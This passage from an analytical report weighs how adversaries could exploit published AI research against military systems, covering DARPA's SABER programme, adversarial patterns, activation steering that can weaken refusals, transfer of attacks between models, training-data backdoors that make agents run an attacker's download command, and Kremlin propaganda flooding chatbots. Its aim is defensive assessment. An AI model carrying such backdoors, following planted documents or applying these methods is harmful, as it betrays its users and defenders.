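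Suppose the vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 12 under attack, so that P is 0.6. Let T be 0.5 and C be 0.4, and give all three equal weight. Then R is 2, and the goal is 2.8. The team could reach the goal by cutting time and cost by about half, without slowing the vehicle any further. A future announcement that SABER met its goals could therefore mean that attacks had become more damaging, or only that they had become quicker and cheaper. Either change would matter to a rival, but the two would call for different defences.

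There are no public findings yet. DARPA's contract with the defence company BAE Systems was awarded on 1 February 2026 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, contract notice, 2026) and is worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation before the vehicle exercise. If those months began with BAE's contract, the vehicle exercise is under way now and the drone exercise will begin in spring 2027.

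Most of the results may stay secret, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher and any publication needs DARPA's approval. The lack of public findings is therefore weak evidence about whether the attacks work. The programme also goes beyond checking American systems. When asked, DARPA said that ways of attacking an opponent's AI-enabled drones would certainly be in scope. Making the tested systems more robust is outside the programme, apart from the feedback that their owners receive.

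### What armies do already

To separate ordinary deception from an attack that draws on machine-learning research, it helps to ask whether the trick would also fool a person and whether someone needed an AI model, the target's or a surrogate, to prepare it. A wooden rocket launcher fools people too, and a carpenter can make it without an AI model. Woo and Lee's sheets fool hardly anyone who looks at the picture, and computing them required the detector.

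The best-known decoys from the war in Ukraine are wooden weapons such as copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, which Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had reason to exaggerate, but Russia and Ukraine have both kept building decoys, which suggests that they find them useful. The decoy guns at Zhurihe are similar, since they would also have fooled an unassisted officer.

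A harder case arose in 2023, when satellite images showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers. Observers first guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used tyres on wings as an example of how easily a computer-vision model stops recognising an aircraft. A person looking at such a picture still sees a bomber, so the trick works only on machines. But like the random sheet in Woo and Lee's experiment, it can be devised without a model.

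There is no well-documented public case of armed forces using a pattern computed to fool an AI model. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that misses a vehicle leaves no record of the miss, and a state that had such a pattern would hide it. Military writing on the subject has long discussed hypothetical cases. For example, *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) opens with American tanks whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire and makes them shoot at their own side. Waltzman and Szayna add that the story comes from a real incident in which the tanks had no computer vision and people made the mistake.

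*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis, gives a better reason why armies might want computed attacks. Strom argues that gunfire pins soldiers down because they fear death, which machines don't, so troops who face autonomous weapons will have to learn to deceive them. He then tried evasion and poisoning attacks on simple classifiers with simulated data.

### Would a state bother with the harder method?

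*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by security researchers, raised this doubt about the whole field. Computing a gradient here means working out which way to change each input to do the most damage, like reading off the signs of the weights in the linear example. The paper argues that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks, and that companies therefore haven't prioritised defences against academic attacks.

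Its evidence is commercial, but the reasoning applies quite well to war. A decoy imitates the object, so its builder doesn't have to know which model will read the image. A heater inside can fool a thermal camera, and metal on the outside can fool radar. A computed pattern exploits one model through one kind of sensor, so each additional sensor needs a separate solution. The decoy also keeps working after the defender retrains the model, at least until the defender's sensors can tell wood from steel.

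The argument is weaker for states than for spammers and thieves, because states can spend years and millions on a single important target and can steal the model. Ordinary deception also works poorly for some tasks, such as moving a real launcher across open ground in daylight. The strongest reason to expect more computed attacks is that human checks are disappearing, and without them it no longer matters whether a person would notice the pattern. The officer in Morocco told CBS News that systems that decide when to fire without a person already exist, but did not say whether anyone has used them in a real operation.

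### Do the two strategic studies disagree?

Kunertova's March 2026 study for NATO seems to support the sceptics, since it finds no new kinds of vulnerability and its experts expect mostly simple attacks. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, disciplined cyber security and a resilient power supply keep the risks manageable.

Six months later, RAND's European branch published *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the British Foreign Office. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* examined five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure and reached more alarming conclusions. Even perceived vulnerability undermines the credibility of British defence with adversaries and allies. Attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions, which makes miscalculation more likely. The technology also reaches non-state groups, which makes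 attackers even harder to identify. The balance between offence and defence "may" tip towards offence. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack meant for conventional forces could accidentally hit nuclear ones.

Kunertova's and RAND's claims conflict less than they appear to. Kunertova's "not new in kind" refers to the ways attackers get in, and she says in the same passage that the consequences are different, because interference with data or models could affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure. RAND's findings are almost all about consequences. The studies agree on the point that matters most in a crisis, which is that foreign interference is hard to distinguish from system failure. Kunertova explains that this is because complex AI systems are prone to accidents of their own. A commander whose detector misses a column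 of tanks may not know for days whether someone fooled it, whether it was foggy, or whether the model had never seen that type of tank.

Kunertova and RAND differ less on escalation than their summaries suggest. The participants in Kunertova's workshop discussed a mass attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region and concluded that NATO's response would depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not the drones used AI. RAND's worry about nuclear command is that someone attacking an AI system could misjudge what he is hitting. Both conclusions can be true, and Kunertova accepts that speed and opacity raise the risk of unintended escalation.

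Sources disagree about how far ordinary protection is enough. Kunertova sees no need for new categories of resilience in the scenario she considers plausible. RAND asks governments to treat such attacks as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem, and to set red lines and establish channels for talking to adversaries during an incident. Kunertova also recommends agreed response thresholds, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. The physical evidence doesn't fully support either position, because network defences cannot stop a printed sheet, but the sheets worked unevenly outdoors.

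The claim about offence and defence is the least certain. The European Leadership Network gives the usual argument for it, that attacking an AI system often takes less skill and money than designing and training one, and that hardening a system against one weakness can reduce its performance or create another weakness. But the relevant comparison is between the cost of a successful attack, including failed attempts and intelligence about the target, and the cost of detecting the attack and retraining the system. Nobody has published those figures for a military system. SABER's score includes time and cost as well as damage, so it could supply the attacker's half of the comparison if DARPA released the results.

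RAND's point about perceived vulnerability holds without such figures and bears directly on publication. An adversary who has read that a printed sheet can hide a car from a detector may conclude that NATO's targeting is weaker than it is and take a risk he would otherwise avoid. An ally may trust shared intelligence less. Both reactions are possible even if the attack does not work on a fielded system. Papers that report failures are valuable for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' finding that most published attacks did poorly on commercial cars, and Woo and Lee's 0.75 in the sun, both make the machines look harder to fool. Kunertova's advice to deter by ambiguity also rests on the premise that a rival's beliefs about the system matter, as well as what he can do to it.

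## Does a rival need the model's weights to exploit interpretability research?

A printed sheet or a planted document affects a model through its input. Interpretability researchers work inside the model, and so would anyone who used their findings directly. Activation steering is the simplest example, because it only adds a vector to the model's activations.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them layer by layer until it picks the next word. Call the list at one layer h, the model's internal state at that point. In a mid-sized model it holds several thousand numbers. Steering replaces h with

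h + a·v

where v is a list of the same length, a direction that researchers have linked to some concept, and a sets the strength of the push. The later layers carry on from the changed numbers as though the model had arrived at them itself.

Tone is a harmless example. To find v, researchers can run a model on friendly and unfriendly reviews, average h over each group and subtract the unfriendly average from the friendly one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this with 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose h had only two numbers, and friendly reviews averaged (0.8, 0.1) and unfriendly ones (0.2, 0.3). Then v is (0.6, −0.2). If the model is about to answer a complaint with h at (0.3, 0.5), adding v at strength 0.5 moves h to (0.6, 0.4), and the reply tends to be warmer. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of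 In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), researchers have reported that similar edits can also weaken a model's refusals.

A strong push also distorts things unrelated to tone, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the push changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. Someone who learns from a paper how to read a concept in a model therefore still has to find out how to change it.

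### Why a user cannot steer a model on someone else's server

The addition happens on the computer that runs the model, and when someone types to ChatGPT, h never leaves OpenAI's servers. The Pentagon's chatbot portal also runs on closed models, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials spent months on security tests before adding ChatGPT to it. A rival who recruited one of the portal's users could still only type prompts and read the replies. An intruder who took over the server could steer the model, but he could also rewrite its answers directly, though less subtly.

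A user hardly needs steering to change the answers he himself receives. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce steering directions on request. It beat the best existing steering methods and did about as well as asking the model in the prompt. But either method, like a jailbreak, changes only the user's own conversation.

Needing the weights is less of an obstacle if the defence system is based on a public model, if someone steals the weights or tampers with them before delivery, or if what a rival learns on one model also applies to another.

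### Which armed forces start from a public model?

Armed forces have good reasons to want a model they can run themselves, since an enemy can cut the link to a data centre and soldiers are not allowed to send secret files over public networks. The US military and its contractors have shown interest in OpenAI's open-weight models because the models can run offline and users can adapt them, according to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

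The company EdgeRunner AI has built a military model in this way. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. The company's system runs on hardware ranging from local servers to laptops and phones. FitzGerald and colleagues report that the model matches or beats the much larger GPT-5 on most of their military tests, but their standard for a match is generous. On the 142 cyber questions, at the medium reasoning setting, it made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, which they count as a tie because the difference could be due to chance on so small a test. An army may accept a somewhat weaker model if it works without a network.

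FitzGerald and colleagues wanted to add military knowledge to a public base model without damaging what it could already do, and they got the best results by changing the weights very little at each training step. The model's scores on general tests did not fall significantly, with one exception. Because the model changed so little, a rival could probably use the base model as a good stand-in for the military product. But test scores don't show whether the model's internal directions stayed the same, and a description of a product is weaker evidence of military use than a record of which units use it.

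Open models are also on their way into classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on secret and top-secret networks, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Most of them sell closed models or cloud computing. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, and that Reflection AI, a start-up that works on open systems, had not yet released a model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rightly argues that open models improve security because their users can inspect them, but a rival can inspect them too.

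China's armed forces seem to rely on public models at least as much. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises procurement records collected by two US House committees. In October 2024 the military sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and in July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range. These notices show only what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. All three developers publish model weights, so American researchers can probably study the base model of a Chinese command system more easily than Chinese researchers can study the Pentagon's portal. Papers on the internals of open models help the side whose opponent uses those models, and at the moment that may well be the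 United States.

A rival who downloads the base model can steer his own copy, which does no harm to people who use the deployed one, but he can also learn from the copy's internal activations. The foreign navy that wanted a summariser to overlook its departing ships could run each draft of a planted page through the base model, a close relative of the summariser, and see how the activations change. The navy would learn far more this way than by checking only whether the page worked. It would still have to get the page in front of the real summariser.

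### Have rivals stolen weights?

US agencies have mostly documented something weaker than theft of weights in public. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation, which means training one's own model on another model's answers. According to MeriTalk, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) also centres on distillation and smuggled chips. China rejects the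 accusations, and Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 model owes its abilities to its own work.

Chinese military researchers distil American models too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely within military networks. They wanted a capable model of their own, and the findings include no case of anyone using a distilled copy to prepare an attack.

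Such a copy would still be a surrogate whose internals its owner can study. Its answers resemble the American model's, but its weights are different, so a direction that changes the copy's tone has no meaning in the original. The distillers have also copied the commercial models, not the government's versions.

Stealing the weights themselves is easier when soldiers carry the model on their own devices. EdgeRunner's model has about 20 billion weights, many of them stored in four bits, so it takes up roughly 10 to 15 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who captures a laptop with the model on it may get the whole thing unless the encryption holds. A closed model in a guarded data centre is much harder to steal, and the thief would need expensive hardware to run it. The nearest public case is the theft of a drone-vision kit from suppliers, rather than from an army, which Anthropic traced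 to a group resembling Russian state hackers.

Stolen weights are more useful to a rival than a public base model because the rival doesn't have to guess how the deployed model differs from the base. But the rival still doesn't run the copy its enemy relies on, so it must reach that copy through its inputs, as it would with only the base model.

### Tampering before delivery

Someone who alters a model before its user receives it changes the copy that the user deploys. This could happen wherever governments build on foreign models. Japan's government helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, and people who looked at its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another model that the Japanese government supported is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.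 None of these is a military system. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that wide use of Chinese models builds security vulnerabilities into foreign systems and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack, even if nobody in Beijing intends it.

Attackers can also target the sites that distribute models. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open models, and reached internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. ITPro reports no altered models, but someone who wanted to alter one would look for the same kind of access.

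Interpretability helps a saboteur less here than one might expect. Steering does not change the model's weights, which *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, counts as an advantage because the user can reverse the steering at any time. For a saboteur this is a drawback, because he would have to change the program that runs the model. That is ordinary software sabotage, which ordinary software checks can catch. If he wants a lasting change in the weights, he can train the model further, as EdgeRunner's engineers did for honest reasons. Knowing the model's internals might help him keep side effects small enough to pass acceptance tests, but he can plant a backdoor without interpretability.

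### Does a direction carry over from one model to another?

Two papers from November 2026 measured how well knowledge of one model's internals carries over to another. Sadeghi and Becker worked with three open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran the same neutral texts through two models at a time and calculated a formula that translates one model's internal states into the other's. After translation, a direction for detecting a concept kept 81 to 91 per cent of its above-chance performance. A direction for changing the model lost more in 11 of 12 pairs. But nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, so the difference between detecting and changing is a tendency at best.

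Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, are more optimistic. They compared how 45 open-weight models arrange words internally, representing each word by the internal push that makes a model more likely to produce it. On a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means the same shape, language models from different families averaged 0.78 in their late layers, against 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Steering directions carried from one language model to another by rotation, which turns the arrangement without stretching it, had 92 per cent of the effect of those carried by the best linear translation. That figure doesn't measure how well a borrowed direction works compared with the model's own.

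They also took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it inside a Qwen model that processes images. Shown a photograph of a dog, the Qwen model answered "elephant". Murphy and Brostow needed access to the inside of the Qwen model, which they ran on their own computer, so the result is less alarming for target recognition than it may seem.

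Fitting a formula that translates directions between models requires the internal states of both. A rival who can see the target's internal states doesn't need a translation, because he can compute the direction in the target itself. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that this usually works better, and describes directions computed in the target as an apparent upper bound on what translated ones can do. Translation also depends on the models being similar. In experiments with Llama 3 and GPT-2 models, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that directions carried over if the two models arranged their output words in similar ways. The translation papers therefore give a rival almost nothing against a closed model. They do make it more plausible that independently trained models respond to the same inputs in similar ways, and a rival can send inputs to a closed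 model without seeing its internals.

### How well do inputs carry over?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran the largest test of this that bears on secrecy. They applied nine published attacks to 181 image classifiers. The attacker prepared altered pictures on eighteen of these, called surrogates, and used them against the others, which the attacker could neither open nor query. Some of the models were "defended", meaning trained or equipped to resist adversarial examples.

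Attackers did better on average when their surrogate matched the target, with a defended surrogate for a defended target and an undefended one for an undefended target. Each side therefore benefits from knowing the other's choice. If, for example, an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time with a matching surrogate and 30 per cent otherwise, an attacker who knows whether the target is defended can succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the defender keeps this secret and both sides choose at random with equal odds, the surrogate matches half the time and the success rate falls to 45 per cent (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30). The defender could disclose that the choice was random without losing this advantage, as long as the result stayed secret.

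The real game is asymmetric. The table compares the assumed numbers with measured results for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The measured figures are the percentage of pictures that the target model misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the attack.

| Surrogate | Assumed: undefended target | Assumed: defended target | CIFAR-10: undefended target | CIFAR-10: defended target | ImageNet: undefended target | ImageNet: defended target |
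|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60 | 30 | 85.6 | 15.7 | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 30 | 60 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| No attack | – | – | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a defended model makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender should always defend. The attacker can work this out, so keeping the choice secret doesn't help. On ImageNet, the defender does best to leave the model undefended about 22 per cent of the time and keep secret when it does so. This lowers the error rate the attacker can cause from 36.4 to 36.1 per cent.

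Knowing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, which covered nine attacks on two sets of pictures, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, this knowledge gave him no advantage on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing whether a model is defended can damage its security. Strictly speaking they are right, but a loss of about one point at most is a weak argument for secrecy. Their game covers only this fact, though. A rival who learned which model a system uses, or which images trained it, would presumably gain more.

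Their other result, that attacks on defended models work better when prepared on defended surrogates, should worry defenders more. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.2, or 3.7 times as much. Earlier tests of transfer had nearly always used undefended surrogates, which is partly why some models looked safe in them. It hardly mattered how robust the defended surrogate was, so an attacker can use almost any defended model he finds online.

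These rates would be lower against a military target for three reasons. The surrogates were trained on the same public image datasets as the targets, whereas a rival doesn't have the drone footage used to train the Pentagon's detectors. The attacks changed individual pixels in digital files, by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, which is finer control than printed sheets allow. The targets, like Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign classifier, only had to name an object, whereas a detector also has to find it.

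### Which findings would help at each level of access

A rival with the weights can compute a direction for tone in one step from a few hundred labelled texts, so a published list of such directions would save little work. Findings that took months to reach would save more, such as which internal patterns make a model trust one source over another, or which visual features a detector uses to tell a launcher from a lorry. These findings matter most when they concern the model that a defence system started from. A detailed account of the internals of gpt-oss-20b is relevant to EdgeRunner's product, while one about an unrelated model is useful mainly for its methods.

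A rival who can only query a model can use a finding about its internals if he can turn that finding into words or pictures. Suppose researchers discovered why a model sometimes treats a sentence in a retrieved document as a command. The rival could not change the model's internals directly, but he could write documents that fit the explanation and test them on the commercial version of a chatbot that the Pentagon also uses. Most interpretability findings are harder to turn into inputs. Studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection are more useful to him because they start from the text.

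A rival who can neither see a model's weights nor query it, as is likely for anyone facing Maven's detectors, gets very little from interpretability research. He can't tell whether a pattern found in a public model exists in the target, and he can't test his guess before he has to rely on it. Fenaux and colleagues' advice on picking a surrogate model would be more useful to him. A contractor's announcement of which open model its product started from would also be more useful, since he could then download a model closely related to his target.

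## Does published data-poisoning research help states corrupt what models learn?

A rival state that cannot open, query or copy a model can still try to poison its data. Security writers use "data poisoning" for at least three activities. A state can flood the web with propaganda, which models absorb in training or quote from a web search. It can plant a backdoor in a model through the training data. Or it can falsify the reports, images and ship positions that a decision-support system uses during a crisis.

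CEPA's policy article *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* uses "data poisoning" to mean flooding. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet for defence contractors, treats a backdoor experiment, prompt injection and Russian propaganda as a single danger. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) separates poisoning from influence operations. An influence operation works only if people read the propaganda, whereas poisoned data can reach people who never see the original, for example through a model's answer. Propaganda written for chatbots fits both descriptions. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by what the attacker has to know. Planting a backdoor in a large language model takes knowledge of how such models learn, much of which comes from published papers, whereas propaganda and forgery existed long before those papers.

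### What 250 documents did

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to control a fixed share of the training data, for instance 0.1 per cent. If so, larger models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

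The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successfully backdoored model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each next word of a text is. They regarded a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage, and in successful attacks the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

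The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may roughly offset the dilution expected from their extra clean text.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack required.

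Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's effect because they could measure it without further training. But no developer releases a model straight after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a mass of web text. Developers then put the model through shorter stages, called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, or whether 250 documents could teach a model anything more complicated than gibberish. In the language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

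A trigger that makes a model output gibberish would be of some use to a state, which could put it into web pages to break a summariser that read them. But the summariser's users would notice at once, and a rival gains far more from an answer that looks normal.

Defence writers have overstated these results. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves instead of posting them online and waiting for a crawler. Yet ExecutiveGov says that posting 250 documents online is enough to plant a backdoor in a model "of any size". The only poisoned data in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with Anthropic were the team's own, but an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) counts the institute among those who have found hostile content in the training data of widely used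 models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) is more careful, concluding that the experiment makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

### What it took to plant a harmful action

Two months after that warning, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then took them through three clean stages of post-training. The resulting agents carry out a user's requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make them run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server.

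Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, of a kind that already appears on that company's computers. An attacker using the file path needs no access to the target at the moment of attack, so a closed network protects less well against this attack than against prompt injection.

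The table shows how often the finished 4-billion-weight agent ran the command. Hu and colleagues mostly report the share of requests on which it ran the command at least once in 32 tries. That is a sensible measure for a persistent attacker, but it looks more alarming than the rate per try.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | At least once in 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 (0.1 per cent of the text) | Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% |
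| About 500,000 | Rare | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 50,000 | Rare | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | Rare | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 250 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |

The figures for 500,000 documents are averages of three training runs, while the others each come from a single run, which is probably why 2,500 documents appear to do better than 50,000. The model trained on 2,500 documents never ran the command without the trigger, so the effect is real but tiny.

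The two measures together also show that the backdoor fired unevenly across requests. If every request with the ordinary trigger had an even chance of setting it off on each try, at least one of 32 tries would almost always succeed. All 32 failed on 7 per cent of requests, so some requests hardly ever set it off. For the rare trigger, a uniform 1.8 per cent chance per try would give a success rate of about 44 per cent over 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²), but the agents' actual rate was 10.5 per cent. Most of the successes must have come from a small group of requests, and an attacker who can't test the finished model doesn't know which ones.

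The backdoor survived post-training, so developers can no longer count on changes in training to disarm poison, although evidence that Shipp and colleagues cited in 2020 had suggested they could. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger, so a buyer who tested only ordinary requests would not have found the backdoor.

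But 250 documents achieved nothing in any of the five runs that used so few, which covered all three model sizes. The attack that worked used 2,000 times as many, or 500,000. The threshold may be well below that, since Hu and colleagues tested no number between 250 and 500,000 with the ordinary trigger on the largest model. It may also fall as models grow. With 500,000 documents, the ordinary trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 13 per cent of requests to the smallest model, 52 per cent to the middle one and 93 per cent to the largest.

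Whether a state could do this to a leading commercial model depends on whether teaching complicated behaviour takes a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the training text. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Hu and colleagues used. Half a million documents might still be enough if the number matters, but the attacker would need 75 million if the share does. Hu and colleagues' main runs all used 100 billion tokens, so they don't show which matters. Even the larger amount may be possible in some corpora. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

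A military target would be harder to attack. The command in the experiment fetched a program from the internet, so it would fail on a network without an internet connection. The attacker would need something harmful that works offline, and Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command. They leave open whether an attacker could as durably plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding subtle flaws to the code an agent writes. The attacker would also have to place his documents before the developer collects its data, possibly years before any crisis, without knowing which model the armed forces will buy. Those documents could also affect his own country's models, because its developers collect text from the same web. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* makes the related legal point that armed forces and civilians share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data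 rarely stay in one military system and can end up in infrastructure or humanitarian work.

Military image recognition is harder to corrupt with this method, because its training pictures come largely from the armed forces' own drones. Still, the techniques discussed in military writing come from published research. Another article from the Lieber Institute lists two methods an opponent could use against American surveillance and targeting: label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong labels, and clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct but use examples that corrupt the model.

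### The Pravda network and its readers

Flooding has a much better-documented history outside the laboratory. The Pravda ("truth") network, which researchers also call Portal Kombat, runs about 150 websites, some with addresses that refer to Ukrainian cities and others to NATO, Donald Trump or Emmanuel Macron, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In 2024 it published more than 3.6 million articles. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains that the network writes hardly anything itself and reposts Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers through sites that look independent. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT*.

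On 6 March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. All ten repeated some of them, and seven cited the network's sites directly.

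The audit doesn't show how much of the 33 per cent came from the chatbots' training and how much from pages they looked up when someone asked a question. Sadeghi and Blachez had written of "retrieved data", which means the looked-up pages, but many readers took the audit as proof that the network had poisoned the chatbots' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) described it that way the next day. A chatbot that cites a site by name has most likely just found it in a search. The developer can fix that by dropping 150 sites from the search results, whereas a claim absorbed in training stays until the next model.

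NewsGuard's earlier work gives another reason for caution. In June 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that chatbots also repeated false stories from a different operation in a third of their answers. Those stories came from fake American local newspapers created by John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The two operations used different methods but produced nearly the same figure. This suggests that the figure depends a good deal on how NewsGuard asks its questions, or on how readily chatbots accept any false story that has appeared in print, and less on anything special about the Pravda network.

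The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network, according to ExecutiveGov. A citation is evidence that a chatbot has encountered a page, but not that it presents the page's claims as true, because it may cite the page to rebut it. The finding is therefore consistent with chatbots repeating falsehoods either often or rarely.

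Estimates of that rate vary widely, mostly because of the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 40 per cent of its answers when only the network has written about the subject, and in 2 per cent when large news organisations have covered it. An auditor who draws 80 per cent of the questions from such neglected subjects will report a rate of about 32 per cent (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 2). One who draws only 10 per cent from them will report about 6 per cent for the same chatbot. A request for an article that assumes the story is true will also produce the falsehood more often than a question about whether it is true. NewsGuard's 15 stories were all falsehoods that the network had pushed, so its figure of 33 per cent is a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use.

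The example also shows why a high rate doesn't prove that the Kremlin has manipulated anyone's model. If chatbots repeat the network's claims mainly on subjects nobody else has written about, they would do the same with any other poor source. The remedy would be reliable reporting on those subjects, in languages and about places that large news organisations ignore. If chatbots preferred the network's version even where good reporting exists, because it appears on so many sites, developers would have to stop counting copies as confirmation. An audit could distinguish the two cases by sorting its questions by how much independent coverage exists. The distinction matters to an intelligence service because its analysts ask about obscure places more often than most people do.

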